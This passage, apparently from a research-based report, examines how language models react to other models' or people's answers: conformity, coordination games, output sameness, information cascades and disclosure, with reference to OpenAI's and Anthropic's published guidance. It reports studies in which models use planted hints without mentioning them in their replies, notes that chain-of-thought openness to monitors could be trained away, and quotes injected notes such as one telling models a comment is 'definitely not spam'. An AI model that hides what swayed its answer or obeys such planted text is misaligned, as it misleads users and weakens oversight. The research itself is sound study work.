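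The researchers looked more closely at Llama 3.1 70B with just two letters, Q and M. After a match, an agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it changed letters 97.3% of the time. Two agents that met again straight after a mismatch would nearly always both change letters and mismatch again, as Opus 4.5 described. Changing partners broke this loop, because agents whose letters had matched kept them and other agents came to adopt the same letter.

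On its first turn, with no memory, the model chose Q and M about equally often. By the third turn it chose M 56% of the time, because it responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. Groups of agents amplified this small bias, so they settled on M more often than chance would predict. Testing only one agent's first answer would not have revealed the bias.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents that had settled on the letter they favoured less abandoned it even without the added agents. An agent joining one of these groups still does best to use the current letter, but the letter's popularity doesn't show that most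 agents would have picked it, or that it is better than the alternative.

Matching people is harder for a model than matching its own copies, because different things may stand out to it than to them. Aharon and colleagues gave models questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham. When the aim was to match, a group of strong open-weight models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option in a shuffled list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, bringing the models to the human level or above. An assistant that has to match people should therefore pay close attention if a prompt shows what a few people chose.

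### Differing, and why copies find it hard

Two holidaymakers who want to avoid crowding the same beach need to make different choices, as do agents searching a building or models giving ideas to the same writer. If they can't see one another's choices, choosing at random works well. With *n* options, a random choice differs from someone else's with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, however the other person chooses. Two assistants that each picked at random from the same twenty baby names would pick the same name only 5% of the time. Random choice works poorly for matching, since it succeeds with probability 1/*n*.

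In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how well people and models can match or differ from others. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some could give any answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer, with each model paired with a copy of itself.

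| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Like people, models adjusted in the right direction when told to match or differ. But their answers were so alike to begin with that they were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time when told to differ, about as often as when it could name anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 61% to 12% when it was told to differ. Pairing different models reduced agreement, but two different models still agreed 36% of the time on average when simply asked to name something.

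The models often worked out that they should pick something obscure, but that doesn't help much if a copy reasons its way to the same obscure city. Telling a model to list many valid answers and then choose one at random improved its results. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, also improved results but made the models worse at matching.

Ballestero and colleagues collected the models' answers in November 2025, and some later models have closed the gap in simple games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired each model with a copy of itself and told both copies that they were playing against the same model. On their scale, 0 was a standard benchmark for players who can't communicate, 1 was the best possible joint result and −1 was the worst. In a game that rewarded different choices, several small open-weight models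 scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

An assistant that reads "three chatbots suggested Elena" has an easier task than these players, because it can rule Elena out. Choosing the replacement at random still helps. Otherwise, if the parents show the same message to three more assistants, all three may suggest Clara.

Failing to differ can have worse results than a dull list of names. Ballestero and colleagues work through an example in which two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's AI can read either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative, so it only matters whether both firms use the same source. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same documents, the share falls to 69%, because they make the same mistakes and compete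 for the same overrated candidates.

Agents also need to recognise whether a situation calls for matching or differing. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents in the cooking game Overcooked went to the same station, leaving nobody to prepare the ingredients that station needed. A rule based on which target stood out instead kept agents apart, even in tasks where they had to meet.

### How alike are models' ideas?

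In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same lack of variety in longer, open-ended replies. They collected real requests that have many good answers and had each model answer 100 of them, fifty times each. They compared replies using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores how similar two lists are, with higher scores for closer meanings. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave a user the same motto, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most called it a river.

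In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept that models repeat themselves but argue that these scores exaggerate it. Replies to the same request share a topic and a style, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief would typically score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, but pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

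Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues never asked people for metaphors. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if asked, they might have chosen that metaphor nearly as often as the models did. The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues partly answers this objection, since people asked to name any city, colour or flower agreed far less than the models did. It doesn't settle the question for longer writing.

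The two teams disagree about the remedy too. Jiang and colleagues think developers should train models to give more varied answers by default. Schaeffer and colleagues show that rewording the request helps. In one prompt, they asked models to consider which metaphor most models would write and then take a different approach. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't reliably increase, however, so the models spread their replies more evenly without clearly producing new ideas. An assistant asked to brainstorm can also consider what most models would suggest and then try something different, even if the user hasn't pasted in other suggestions.

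### Choosing between words that both fit

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) ran the most direct test of how current frontier models react to peer answers on a nearly arbitrary choice, reported in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. In October 2026 they gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ten sentences, each with a missing word, such as one about hikers who climb a mountain for its "____ view". Each model filled in each blank 100 times, and any word it used at least five times counted as one of its preferred words.

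The researchers then offered the model four words and asked for the most appropriate. Two were the pair they were testing, such as the model's favourite word and another word it preferred. The model answered 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants. These participants all chose the word in the pair that the model had picked less often alone.

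Both words were among the model's preferred ones in 36 of the 396 questions. In these, one participant raised the share of answers that chose the participants' word by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. The increase changed little between five and ten participants. With ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The researchers also tested words that the model had never written in the blank. With ten participants, the increase was 30 points for near-synonyms of its favourite, 24 for words that shared part of the meaning, and zero for words with a very different meaning. The table gives some individual results.

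| Model | Usual word | Participants' word | Chosen alone | Chosen with ten participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | breathtaking | spectacular | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol | breathtaking | obstructed | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | dread | unease | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | empty | deserted | 43% | 2% |

GPT-6 Sol conformed when it changed its answer to "spectacular", but it is hard to call that a mistake, because the user gets a good sentence whether hikers look forward to a spectacular view or a breathtaking one. Other people's choices are also some evidence of which word fits best, since a word's fit depends partly on how people use it. A large shift can be reasonable on a close call. If a model is evenly split between two words and a participant who is right 70% of the time chooses one, the model should move to 70% for that word, and to about 99% if five such participants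 choose it.

That argument doesn't cover every result. GPT-6 Sol chose "spectacular" in none of 100 answers when asked alone, and in 99 of 100 after seeing just two participants' answers. If those shares reflected its confidence, each participant would have to be right about 99% of the time to justify the change. The shares may not reflect confidence, since a model with a slight preference can give the same answer every time. But the model was probably doing more than weighing evidence about English usage. Switching words does no harm when both fit equally well. It would matter to a novelist who wanted several independent opinions, or if the new word weakened the sentence, as "unease" does when the writer means "dread".

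The zero for distant words is reassuring, but many of them barely made sense in the sentence, such as "obstructed" for the view that someone climbs a mountain to see. The result shows that the models' choices still depended on whether a word fitted. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could nonetheless lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible changes, though they didn't test this.

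Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the group on one sentence, about an almost empty gallery. It chose "deserted" 43% of the time when answering alone, but almost never after the participants had chosen it. Claude Opus 5.5 did something similar on another sentence, but only with one participant. These were the only two reliable moves of this kind among the 396 questions. They look contrarian, but they are as harmless as most of the conformity, since both words fit.

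### Votes on a bowl of fruit

Following others can do harm even when the options are equally good. Bito and colleagues told each model that it was one of twenty people voting on which fruit to display. If the vote is meant to find out which fruit most people prefer, each person should vote for their own favourite. A model that prefers the apple but copies two people who like bananas makes the banana look more popular than it is.

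Four of the six models were more likely to follow the others when the ballot was named than when it was secret. The researchers then kept the ballot named and added that the vote would count in a performance review, and five models conformed more. Four conformed more when told that the others were regular teammates rather than people they would never work with again. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't react to any of these changes.

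Four models also followed a speaker more readily after reading that colleagues had backed that speaker in earlier meetings. Three were somewhat more likely to follow a stranger in the same colour of shirt as well, but one was less likely to.

None of these details makes a banana a better choice, so the results fit normative influence, but they don't show that the models wanted approval. The prompt gave each model a name, a preference and a place in a meeting, so the model may have been predicting how a person in that position would vote, which would have the same effect on anyone who relies on the vote.

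Bito and colleagues looked for signs that one model, Llama 3.1 70B, processes normative and informational conformity separately. They recorded the model's *activations*, the list of numbers each layer produces as it reads a prompt, and measured how these changed when the ballot was named instead of secret. They did the same for a prompt saying that the others had seen the room's wall colour and lighting, compared with one saying they had not. The two changes pointed in different directions up to about layer 25 and quickly became more alike in the last five layers. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of conformity differently at first and then turns both into the same vote.

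A simpler explanation for the early difference is that the prompts covered different topics. One pair differed in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting, and a model's activations would differ between those topics even if neither sentence affected its vote. Rewording the sentences while keeping their meaning would show how much of the difference comes from the wording. A stronger test would be to add the "named ballot" change directly to the model's activations during a secret vote and check whether the model then followed the others more often.

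## What the reply should say about the other answers

What the reply should say about the other answers depends on what the user is trying to find out and how the assistant reached its conclusion. Suppose an assistant reads five votes for Russia but concludes that France has the most time zones. A user settling a pub quiz may only need the word "France", but a user who pasted in the votes because they looked suspicious also needs to know why the assistant disagrees with them.

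### From the question to the reply

The assistant should work out its own answer before it weighs the others. It can't do this perfectly, because the peer answers are already in its prompt, but it can start by listing France's overseas territories and their time zones instead of asking why five models might have said Russia. A developer can do better by sending the question alone first and adding the peer answers afterwards, an order the forecasting studies also support. The assistant should still treat its first answer as provisional, because when Qu and colleagues had models write out their reasoning first, the models became harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

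The assistant should then compare reasons as well as conclusions. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), researchers showed models either the full messages of peers, at least one of whom disagreed, or only the peers' final answers or reasoning. Most of the influence came from the reasoning, but the models were also swayed by who appeared to have written it. When the researchers labelled a peer's message as the model's own earlier reply, without changing its text, the odds between the competing answers shifted by a factor of two to four, depending on the model.

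Models may also favour longer explanations. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compared two models whose explanations averaged 23 words and 7 words. Both models favoured the longer ones, even when the researchers swapped the labels so that each model saw the other's explanation as its own. The longer explanations did contain more argument, so favouring them may have been good judgment. But an assistant that reads one detailed reply and four short ones should check that the detail is relevant to the question.

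Comparing the reasons behind two answers often shows exactly where they disagree. If one model answers Russia and another answers France when asked which country has the most time zones, both probably count eleven for Russia. They disagree about France, most likely because one of them left out the overseas territories. The assistant can check this by rereading the question and counting the zones. If it can't check, perhaps because a medical disagreement depends on an unpublished trial, it should tell the user what remains unresolved, which is more useful than just saying that sources differ.

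If the assistant changes its answer, the reply should give the real reason. For example, "I first counted only mainland France, but your question includes overseas territories" lets the user check the correction. If the assistant changed its answer only because of the other answers, it should say so: "I would have said Russia, but several sources that seem to be independent say France, and I couldn't check." Making up an argument for France would make the answer look better supported than it was.

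### Three questions, with good and bad replies

The first example is the time-zone question with its five votes for Russia.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Recommended | "France, with twelve time zones to Russia's eleven. The other models may have left out France's overseas territories. Without those, Russia would come first." |
| Deferential | "Russia. All five models agree, and it's by far the largest country, so you can be confident in that answer." |
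| Contrarian | "Not Russia. Chatbots repeat each other's mistakes, so five matching answers are a warning sign. It's France." |

The deferential reply treats five models as five separate pieces of evidence. It also offers Russia's size as support, when size is probably what misled the models. The contrarian reply is right about France, but its only argument is that the other models agree, which gives the user nothing to check.

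The second user asks whether it is wrong to read a fourteen-year-old's messages without telling her, and adds that 70% of parents in a poll said it is not.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Recommended | "The poll suggests that most parents wouldn't blame you, but it doesn't show whether this is fair to your daughter. A specific danger, such as an adult stranger contacting her, is a much stronger reason than general worry. If it's general worry, you could tell her that you'll sometimes check, which is less likely to damage her trust. Has something in particular happened?" |
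| Deferential | "No, it isn't wrong. Most parents agree with you, so there's no need to feel guilty." |
| Contrarian | "Yes, it's wrong. That 70% just shows how little parents respect teenagers' privacy." |

In the deferential reply, the assistant uses a count of opinions to settle a moral question. It also assumes the user wants permission, although someone comfortable with the idea might not have asked. In the contrarian reply, it makes the opposite mistake by treating the majority as evidence of bad motives. The assistant doesn't ask about the danger in either reply, though the danger matters more than whether the figure is 70% or 30%. Some parents would weigh privacy and safety differently than the assistant does in the recommended reply, but they could see which considerations it relied on.

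The third user wants a name for a grey kitten and mentions that three chatbots suggested Smoky.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Recommended | "How about Pewter, Moth or Juniper? I'd pick Moth for a small grey cat." |
| Deferential | "Smoky! Three chatbots chose it independently, so it's clearly the best fit." |
| Contrarian | "Anything but Smoky, which is what every unimaginative chatbot suggests. Call the kitten Tangerine." |

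The deferential reply treats a matter of taste as if it had a correct answer, and repeats a name the user already has. The contrarian reply insults a name the family may like, and Tangerine is an odd choice for a grey cat unless they enjoy the joke. The recommended reply doesn't mention the other chatbots, because the user already knows their suggestions and the new names show that the assistant took them into account.

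### Why a silent change misleads, and when disclosure is clutter

People ask for a second opinion partly to find out whether two sources agree. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a yes/no question, then takes its answer to an assistant. If each is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the assistant's agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 80% to about 94%.

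Now suppose the assistant silently adopts the chatbot's answer in half of the cases where it disagrees. It will then agree on 90% of the questions the chatbot gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the chatbot is right by only 1.5, so the user should be 86% sure. A user who doesn't know about the silent changes will still be 94% sure. In the cases where the assistant hid a disagreement, the figure should be 50%, and the user would have good reason to look further.

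Disclosure matters less when the assistant changes its answer after a real check. If it recounts the time zones and finds its own mistake, the count supports the new answer whether or not the user hears about the old one. Disclosure matters most when the assistant relied on the other answers because it couldn't check them.

There is a reasonable case against disclosing everything. An assistant recommending a kettle may have read hundreds of star ratings, and explaining how each one affected it would bury the recommendation. A program that accepts only a single letter can't use a paragraph about the other voters. Long explanations can also give a false impression of openness, because a model's description of its own reasoning may be wrong. An assistant that can't tell whether the votes affected it shouldn't tell the user that they didn't.

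OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. When an assistant has a lot to explain about the possible side effects of its advice or actions, OpenAI wants it to give the key points first and more detail on request. A reply can handle other models' answers the same way, and one sentence about them will usually be enough.

The reply should generally mention the other answers if doing so would change what the user believes or does. It probably would if the user asked for a second opinion, if the assistant changed its answer because of the others, or if an important disagreement remains. It might also help a user who is plainly relying on the number of votes. A user who asks for the boiling point of water gains little from hearing that four search results agree. If the user asks for a one-word reply, the assistant should normally give one,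 but if sources conflict on a drug dose, it may need to add a short warning that they do.

### Do models admit that something influenced them?

Researchers have studied this mostly by planting hints in prompts. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could give plausible step-by-step explanations without mentioning what had biased their answers. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was (A), which pushed the models towards (A) on the next question.

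*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought before they reply, so they seemed to offer a way to see such influences. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving models hints to the answers. According to Young's summary of the results in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often used a hint without mentioning it, and acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

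Young then asked whether models that acknowledge a hint in their reasoning also acknowledge it in their reply. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the reply separately for words related to the hint.

| Words related to the hint appeared in | Share of cases |
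|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the reply | 32.4% |
| The reasoning only | 55.4% |
| The reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint closest to a peer answer appealed to a professor's authority. The models were more open about this hint than any other. In 58.8% of the cases they mentioned the authority in both the reasoning and the reply, and in another 38.7% they mentioned it only in the reasoning. With a hint that encouraged them to stay consistent with a previous answer, 72.2% of the time they mentioned it only in the reasoning.

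These figures don't measure deliberate concealment. A reply is much shorter than the reasoning, so it is less likely to contain any given word, and words such as "source" or "sequence" can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint. A model may also mention a professor without relying on that professor. The study didn't limit these cases to answers that the hint had changed, so some models may have chosen the same wrong option without it. Young also cites a companion study in which the choice of scoring method alone changed the measured honesty of the reasoning by up to 30 percentage points.

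Models differ greatly in how openly they acknowledge hints. An assistant can also be open about outside influence and still give in to it too easily. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained hint-related words in 93% of 819 cases, but its replies never did. For Qwen3.5-27B, such words appeared in the reasoning but not the reply in only 19.6% of cases. Yet in *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested the same 12 models, hints swayed Qwen3.5-27B most often, at 44.6% on average. They swayed MiniMax-M2.5 least often, at 20.2%, but it left the hint out of its reply in most of the cases that Young examined.

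Differences between a model's reasoning and its reply matter because users may never see the reasoning. OpenAI explains in the 2025 Model Spec that its models' chain of thought can be hidden from users and developers except in summary. If a model mentions only in its chain of thought that it followed five votes, that may help OpenAI monitor the model, but the user could miss it.

Where the model finds the information may also affect whether it admits using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Either the user's message or a tool's output revealed the user's political leaning or another preference. To count as an admission, the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, not just mention it.

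All 15 models met this standard less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also met it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated it. Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tools for seven of them, but in some cases only because they became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

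Gema and colleagues tested users' preferences, not other people's answers. If the same pattern holds for those answers, an assistant will be more open about a poll the user pastes in than about one it finds by searching. That would be unfortunate, because the user already knows about the pasted poll.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with hints that they had to decode, for instance by multiplying large numbers. When nobody told them to hide it, the models tended to write out how they used the hint, even if they could have decoded it silently. The researchers suspect that this openness comes from training, and warn that training that rewards evading a monitor could remove it. The test looked at the models' reasoning rather than their replies, so it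 doesn't show that users would learn about the hint.

A model that gives in to a majority may also keep traces of the answer it abandoned. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, and looked for that fact in the models' internal activations. Models that had given in still represented, on average, the fact behind their original answer. They also represented a fact associated with the majority's answer, although no peer had stated it. The paper did not test whether a single model held both facts at the same moment. If such traces are reliable, developers might one day use them to detect hidden disagreement, but the traces don't show that a model could describe that disagreement accurately in a reply.

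None of these experiments directly tests how an assistant replies to a user who wants a second opinion. A direct test would compare the assistant's answers with and without other models' answers in the prompt, and check whether the reply mentions the change when the two differ. The 2026 judge wrote that popularity is no measure of accuracy to explain why it rejected a majority, so the remark doesn't show how openly it would explain following one.

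### What OpenAI's published rules imply

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives quoted text, attachments and tool results no authority by default. If a pasted chatbot reply ends with "tell the user that Russia is correct", the assistant should treat that line as information, not an order. But this rule is about instructions, and most of other models' answers are claims, which can be good evidence even if their author has no authority over the assistant.

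One of OpenAI's examples comes closer to a planted vote. A developer asks the model whether a comment is spam, and the comment includes a note telling language models that it is "definitely not spam". OpenAI's correct answer is that the comment is spam. The model has to judge the comment for itself rather than adopt the note's verdict.

Under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, the factual parts of a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. Five answers in the prompt are new information, unlike "I'm sure it's Russia, right?", which is mostly a change of phrasing. An assistant that applied the rule too literally could ignore well-informed sources just because they are in the prompt. The rule also concerns the user's opinion, so it doesn't specify how much weight third parties deserve.

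The Spec treats different kinds of question differently, as a reply about other models' answers should. For factual questions, OpenAI wants answers based on evidence from reliable sources. For personal preferences, it wants casual conversation that respects the user's taste. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally give context, including laws and social norms, without taking a side. It should still plainly condemn fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. In a reply about euthanasia, a poll on assisted dying would serve as context.

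OpenAI also asks the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A poll could therefore change how much space each side gets, even if the assistant never endorses the majority, so it is important to know whom the poll asked.

OpenAI tells the assistant to express doubt whenever that would or should influence what the user does, and to prefer ordinary language to percentages. An assistant whose confidence fell from 80% to 56% after it read five similar models' answers should therefore write something like "I think it's France, but I'm less sure than I was." OpenAI also says the assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that deliberately hides a change of answer from someone who asked for a second opinion could be doing this. If the assistant doesn't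 notice the change, the omission isn't deliberate, but it misleads the user just as much.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance could apply when a user treats a pasted answer as established fact.

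The larger reorganisation came on October 29, 2026, with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values, two of which bear closely on disclosure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and the other, human agency, includes helping people understand and choose for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

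The new version also has guidance on using context from memories, earlier conversations and tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz sums up part of the advice as integrating such information "silently or naturally" where possible. That makes sense for a user's preference for metric units, but it would be bad advice when another model's answer has just changed the assistant's mind. Newsroom America describes the guidance as a way of understanding people's intentions and preferences, so OpenAI probably didn't have the second case in mind.

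These are statements of what OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully live up to them.

### What Anthropic's constitution implies

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two documents often agree on how to treat peer answers. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, so that its confidence matches how often it is right, and to be open about its confidence and reasoning. It also wants the reasoning before a reply to reflect the true reasons for Claude's behaviour and to be continuous with the reply. A model that chose an answer in its reasoning because of five votes, then gave only an unrelated argument in its reply, would not meet this standard.

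Anthropic says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. This supports keeping a well-checked answer when nine experts in a prompt reject it, but it is no reason to disagree with experts by default. On contested political topics, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its own opinions, but it also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. If a prompt includes a poll on assisted dying, Claude should still give balanced information and generally keep its opinion to itself, but if the poll is about the shape of the Earth, Claude should say that the Earth is round.

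Under the constitution, Claude should also treat the agents it works with much like colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, while staying on guard and raising disagreements. It should treat instructions from agents with no authority over it as information. If the agents around it, including its own copies, drift towards something harmful or deceptive, it should not go along with them. This advice doesn't cover how much weight Claude should give to agreement among honest agents, which may all have made the same factual mistake.

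Anthropic comes closest to addressing that question when it explains how Claude differs from a human professional. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes can compound. Anthropic treats this as a reason for Claude to be careful in its own choices. For the same reason, if a user has collected four matching replies from Claude, Claude should tell the user that the replies are closer to one opinion than to four.

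## When one assistant's answer becomes the next one's evidence

If each copy of Claude reads the earlier copies' replies before writing its own, the later replies may add no evidence. Information cascades like this can also form among different models or people, and can lead a large group to the wrong answer even when every member reasons well.

### How sensible copying leads a group astray

Economists introduced the idea in two 1992 papers, Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. The simplest version of the model comes from a 2021 review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues.

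Suppose assistants take turns judging whether a photograph is real or fake, which are equally likely at the start. Each assistant forms its own impression of the photograph, which is right two times in three. It also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the impressions behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it goes with its own impression.

The first assistant reports its impression, say "real". If the second also has the impression "real", it agrees. If its impression is "fake", the two impressions cancel out, so it goes with its own and answers "fake". Either way, the first two answers show both assistants' impressions.

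If the first two assistants both said "real", the third should say "real" too, even if the photograph looks fake to it. Two impressions outweigh one, so the odds that the photograph is real are still 2 to 1. The fourth assistant knows that the third would have said "real" either way, so it learns nothing from the third verdict and faces the same choice. Every later assistant therefore says "real" as well. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third assistant is in the same position as the first.

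Two assistants in a row are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. The rest of the time they disagree, and the next two start over. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to settle on the right answer as the wrong one, so the group is wrong one time in five. Adding a thousand more assistants doesn't help, because on average only 3.6 assistants use their own judgment before the copying starts.

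A majority vote among assistants who can't see one another's verdicts does much better. It is wrong 17% of the time with seven voters, 12% with eleven, and less than 0.1% with 101. These figures assume independent errors. A vote among models that share mistakes would gain less, because they amount to fewer independent voters.

Copying is still the best choice for each assistant. By following the first two verdicts, the third is right 80% of the time instead of 67%. But later assistants can no longer infer from its verdict what it saw. The 1992 model shows how much this matters. In that model, someone with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin instead of following their own impression. This makes the second verdict less informative, and the group goes wrong two times in seven.

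The order of the impressions matters too. If the first four are real, real, fake, fake, everyone ends up saying "real", but if the same four come in the order fake, fake, real, real, everyone ends up saying "fake".

Someone who reads a thousand matching verdicts from such a line should be only 80% sure that they are right. Cascades are fragile for the same reason, and one assistant that finds the original camera file could rightly overturn all thousand verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues report Smith and Sørensen's general result that, in a model with two options, the group eventually learns the truth only if there is no limit to how strong one member's private evidence can be.

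### One message can be enough

Unlike the assistants in this model, real ones don't weigh evidence perfectly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model pass its work to a second, which also had the documents or database description it needed to answer. They tested five receiving models on five sets of questions. Among 2,667 cases that the second model usually got right without the message, it answered wrongly 11.1% of the time after reading the message. For one combination of model and task, the rate was 32%. Both figures include cases where the message was right, so wrong messages did harm at higher rates than these.

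In 77 of the 82 harmful changes the researchers examined, the second model gave the first model's exact wrong answer. Asking again didn't explain this, because on the database questions GPT-4o-mini lost 17 right answers after reading the message but only 2 on a second try without one. The source's label made no clear difference. Models followed a message from an "unverified tool" about as often as one from a teammate.

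How far copying spreads depends on how each agent responds to the number of others it sees doing the same thing. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The researchers could predict whether a post would spread through a whole network by testing a single agent, but only if they measured how its response changed with the number of contacts who had shared the post. Asking the agent about the post without this information was not enough.

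### Music Lab

People's tastes can reinforce one another in a similar way. For the Music Lab study, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to the songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

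The researchers divided the second group into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and visitors saw only their own world's counts. If the counts had no effect, the same songs should have succeeded in every world. The researchers could also measure a song's appeal by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts.

When the counts were visible, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the most popular songs differed more from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

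Salganik and colleagues say this resembles an information cascade but is not identical to one. Visitors could listen to a song and judge it for themselves, so their downloads still added some information. *Leading the Herd astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which the researchers reversed the true popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

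### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the design with 13 models. It used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could know from its training which were popular. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It then picked four titles, read the lyrics of those songs without any audio, and said whether it would recommend each one.

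Each model had 17 worlds, and all the agents in a world ran on that model. In one world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any counts. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw how many earlier agents had recommended every song, with the titles in random order. In eight with strong influence, agents also saw the counts, but the titles were sorted from most to least recommended. The agents took turns, and each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw.

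The researchers used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how far the counts had shifted the recommendations. It multiplies each song's share of recommendations in the influenced world by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to its share without counts, then adds up the results. It is zero if the counts changed nothing. A song that rises from 2% to 20% of recommendations contributes about 0.46.

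On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people in Music Lab did under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as much as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times that figure.

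Outcomes also varied more between worlds. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people, but the models that don't reason were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people.

The researchers then compared two predictors of a song's success. The table shows how closely popularity in the influenced worlds correlated with popularity when nobody saw counts, and how closely the first 30 participants' choices in a world correlated with everyone else's.

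| Participants | Popularity without counts, weak influence | Popularity without counts, strong influence | First 30 choosers, weak influence | First 30 choosers, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
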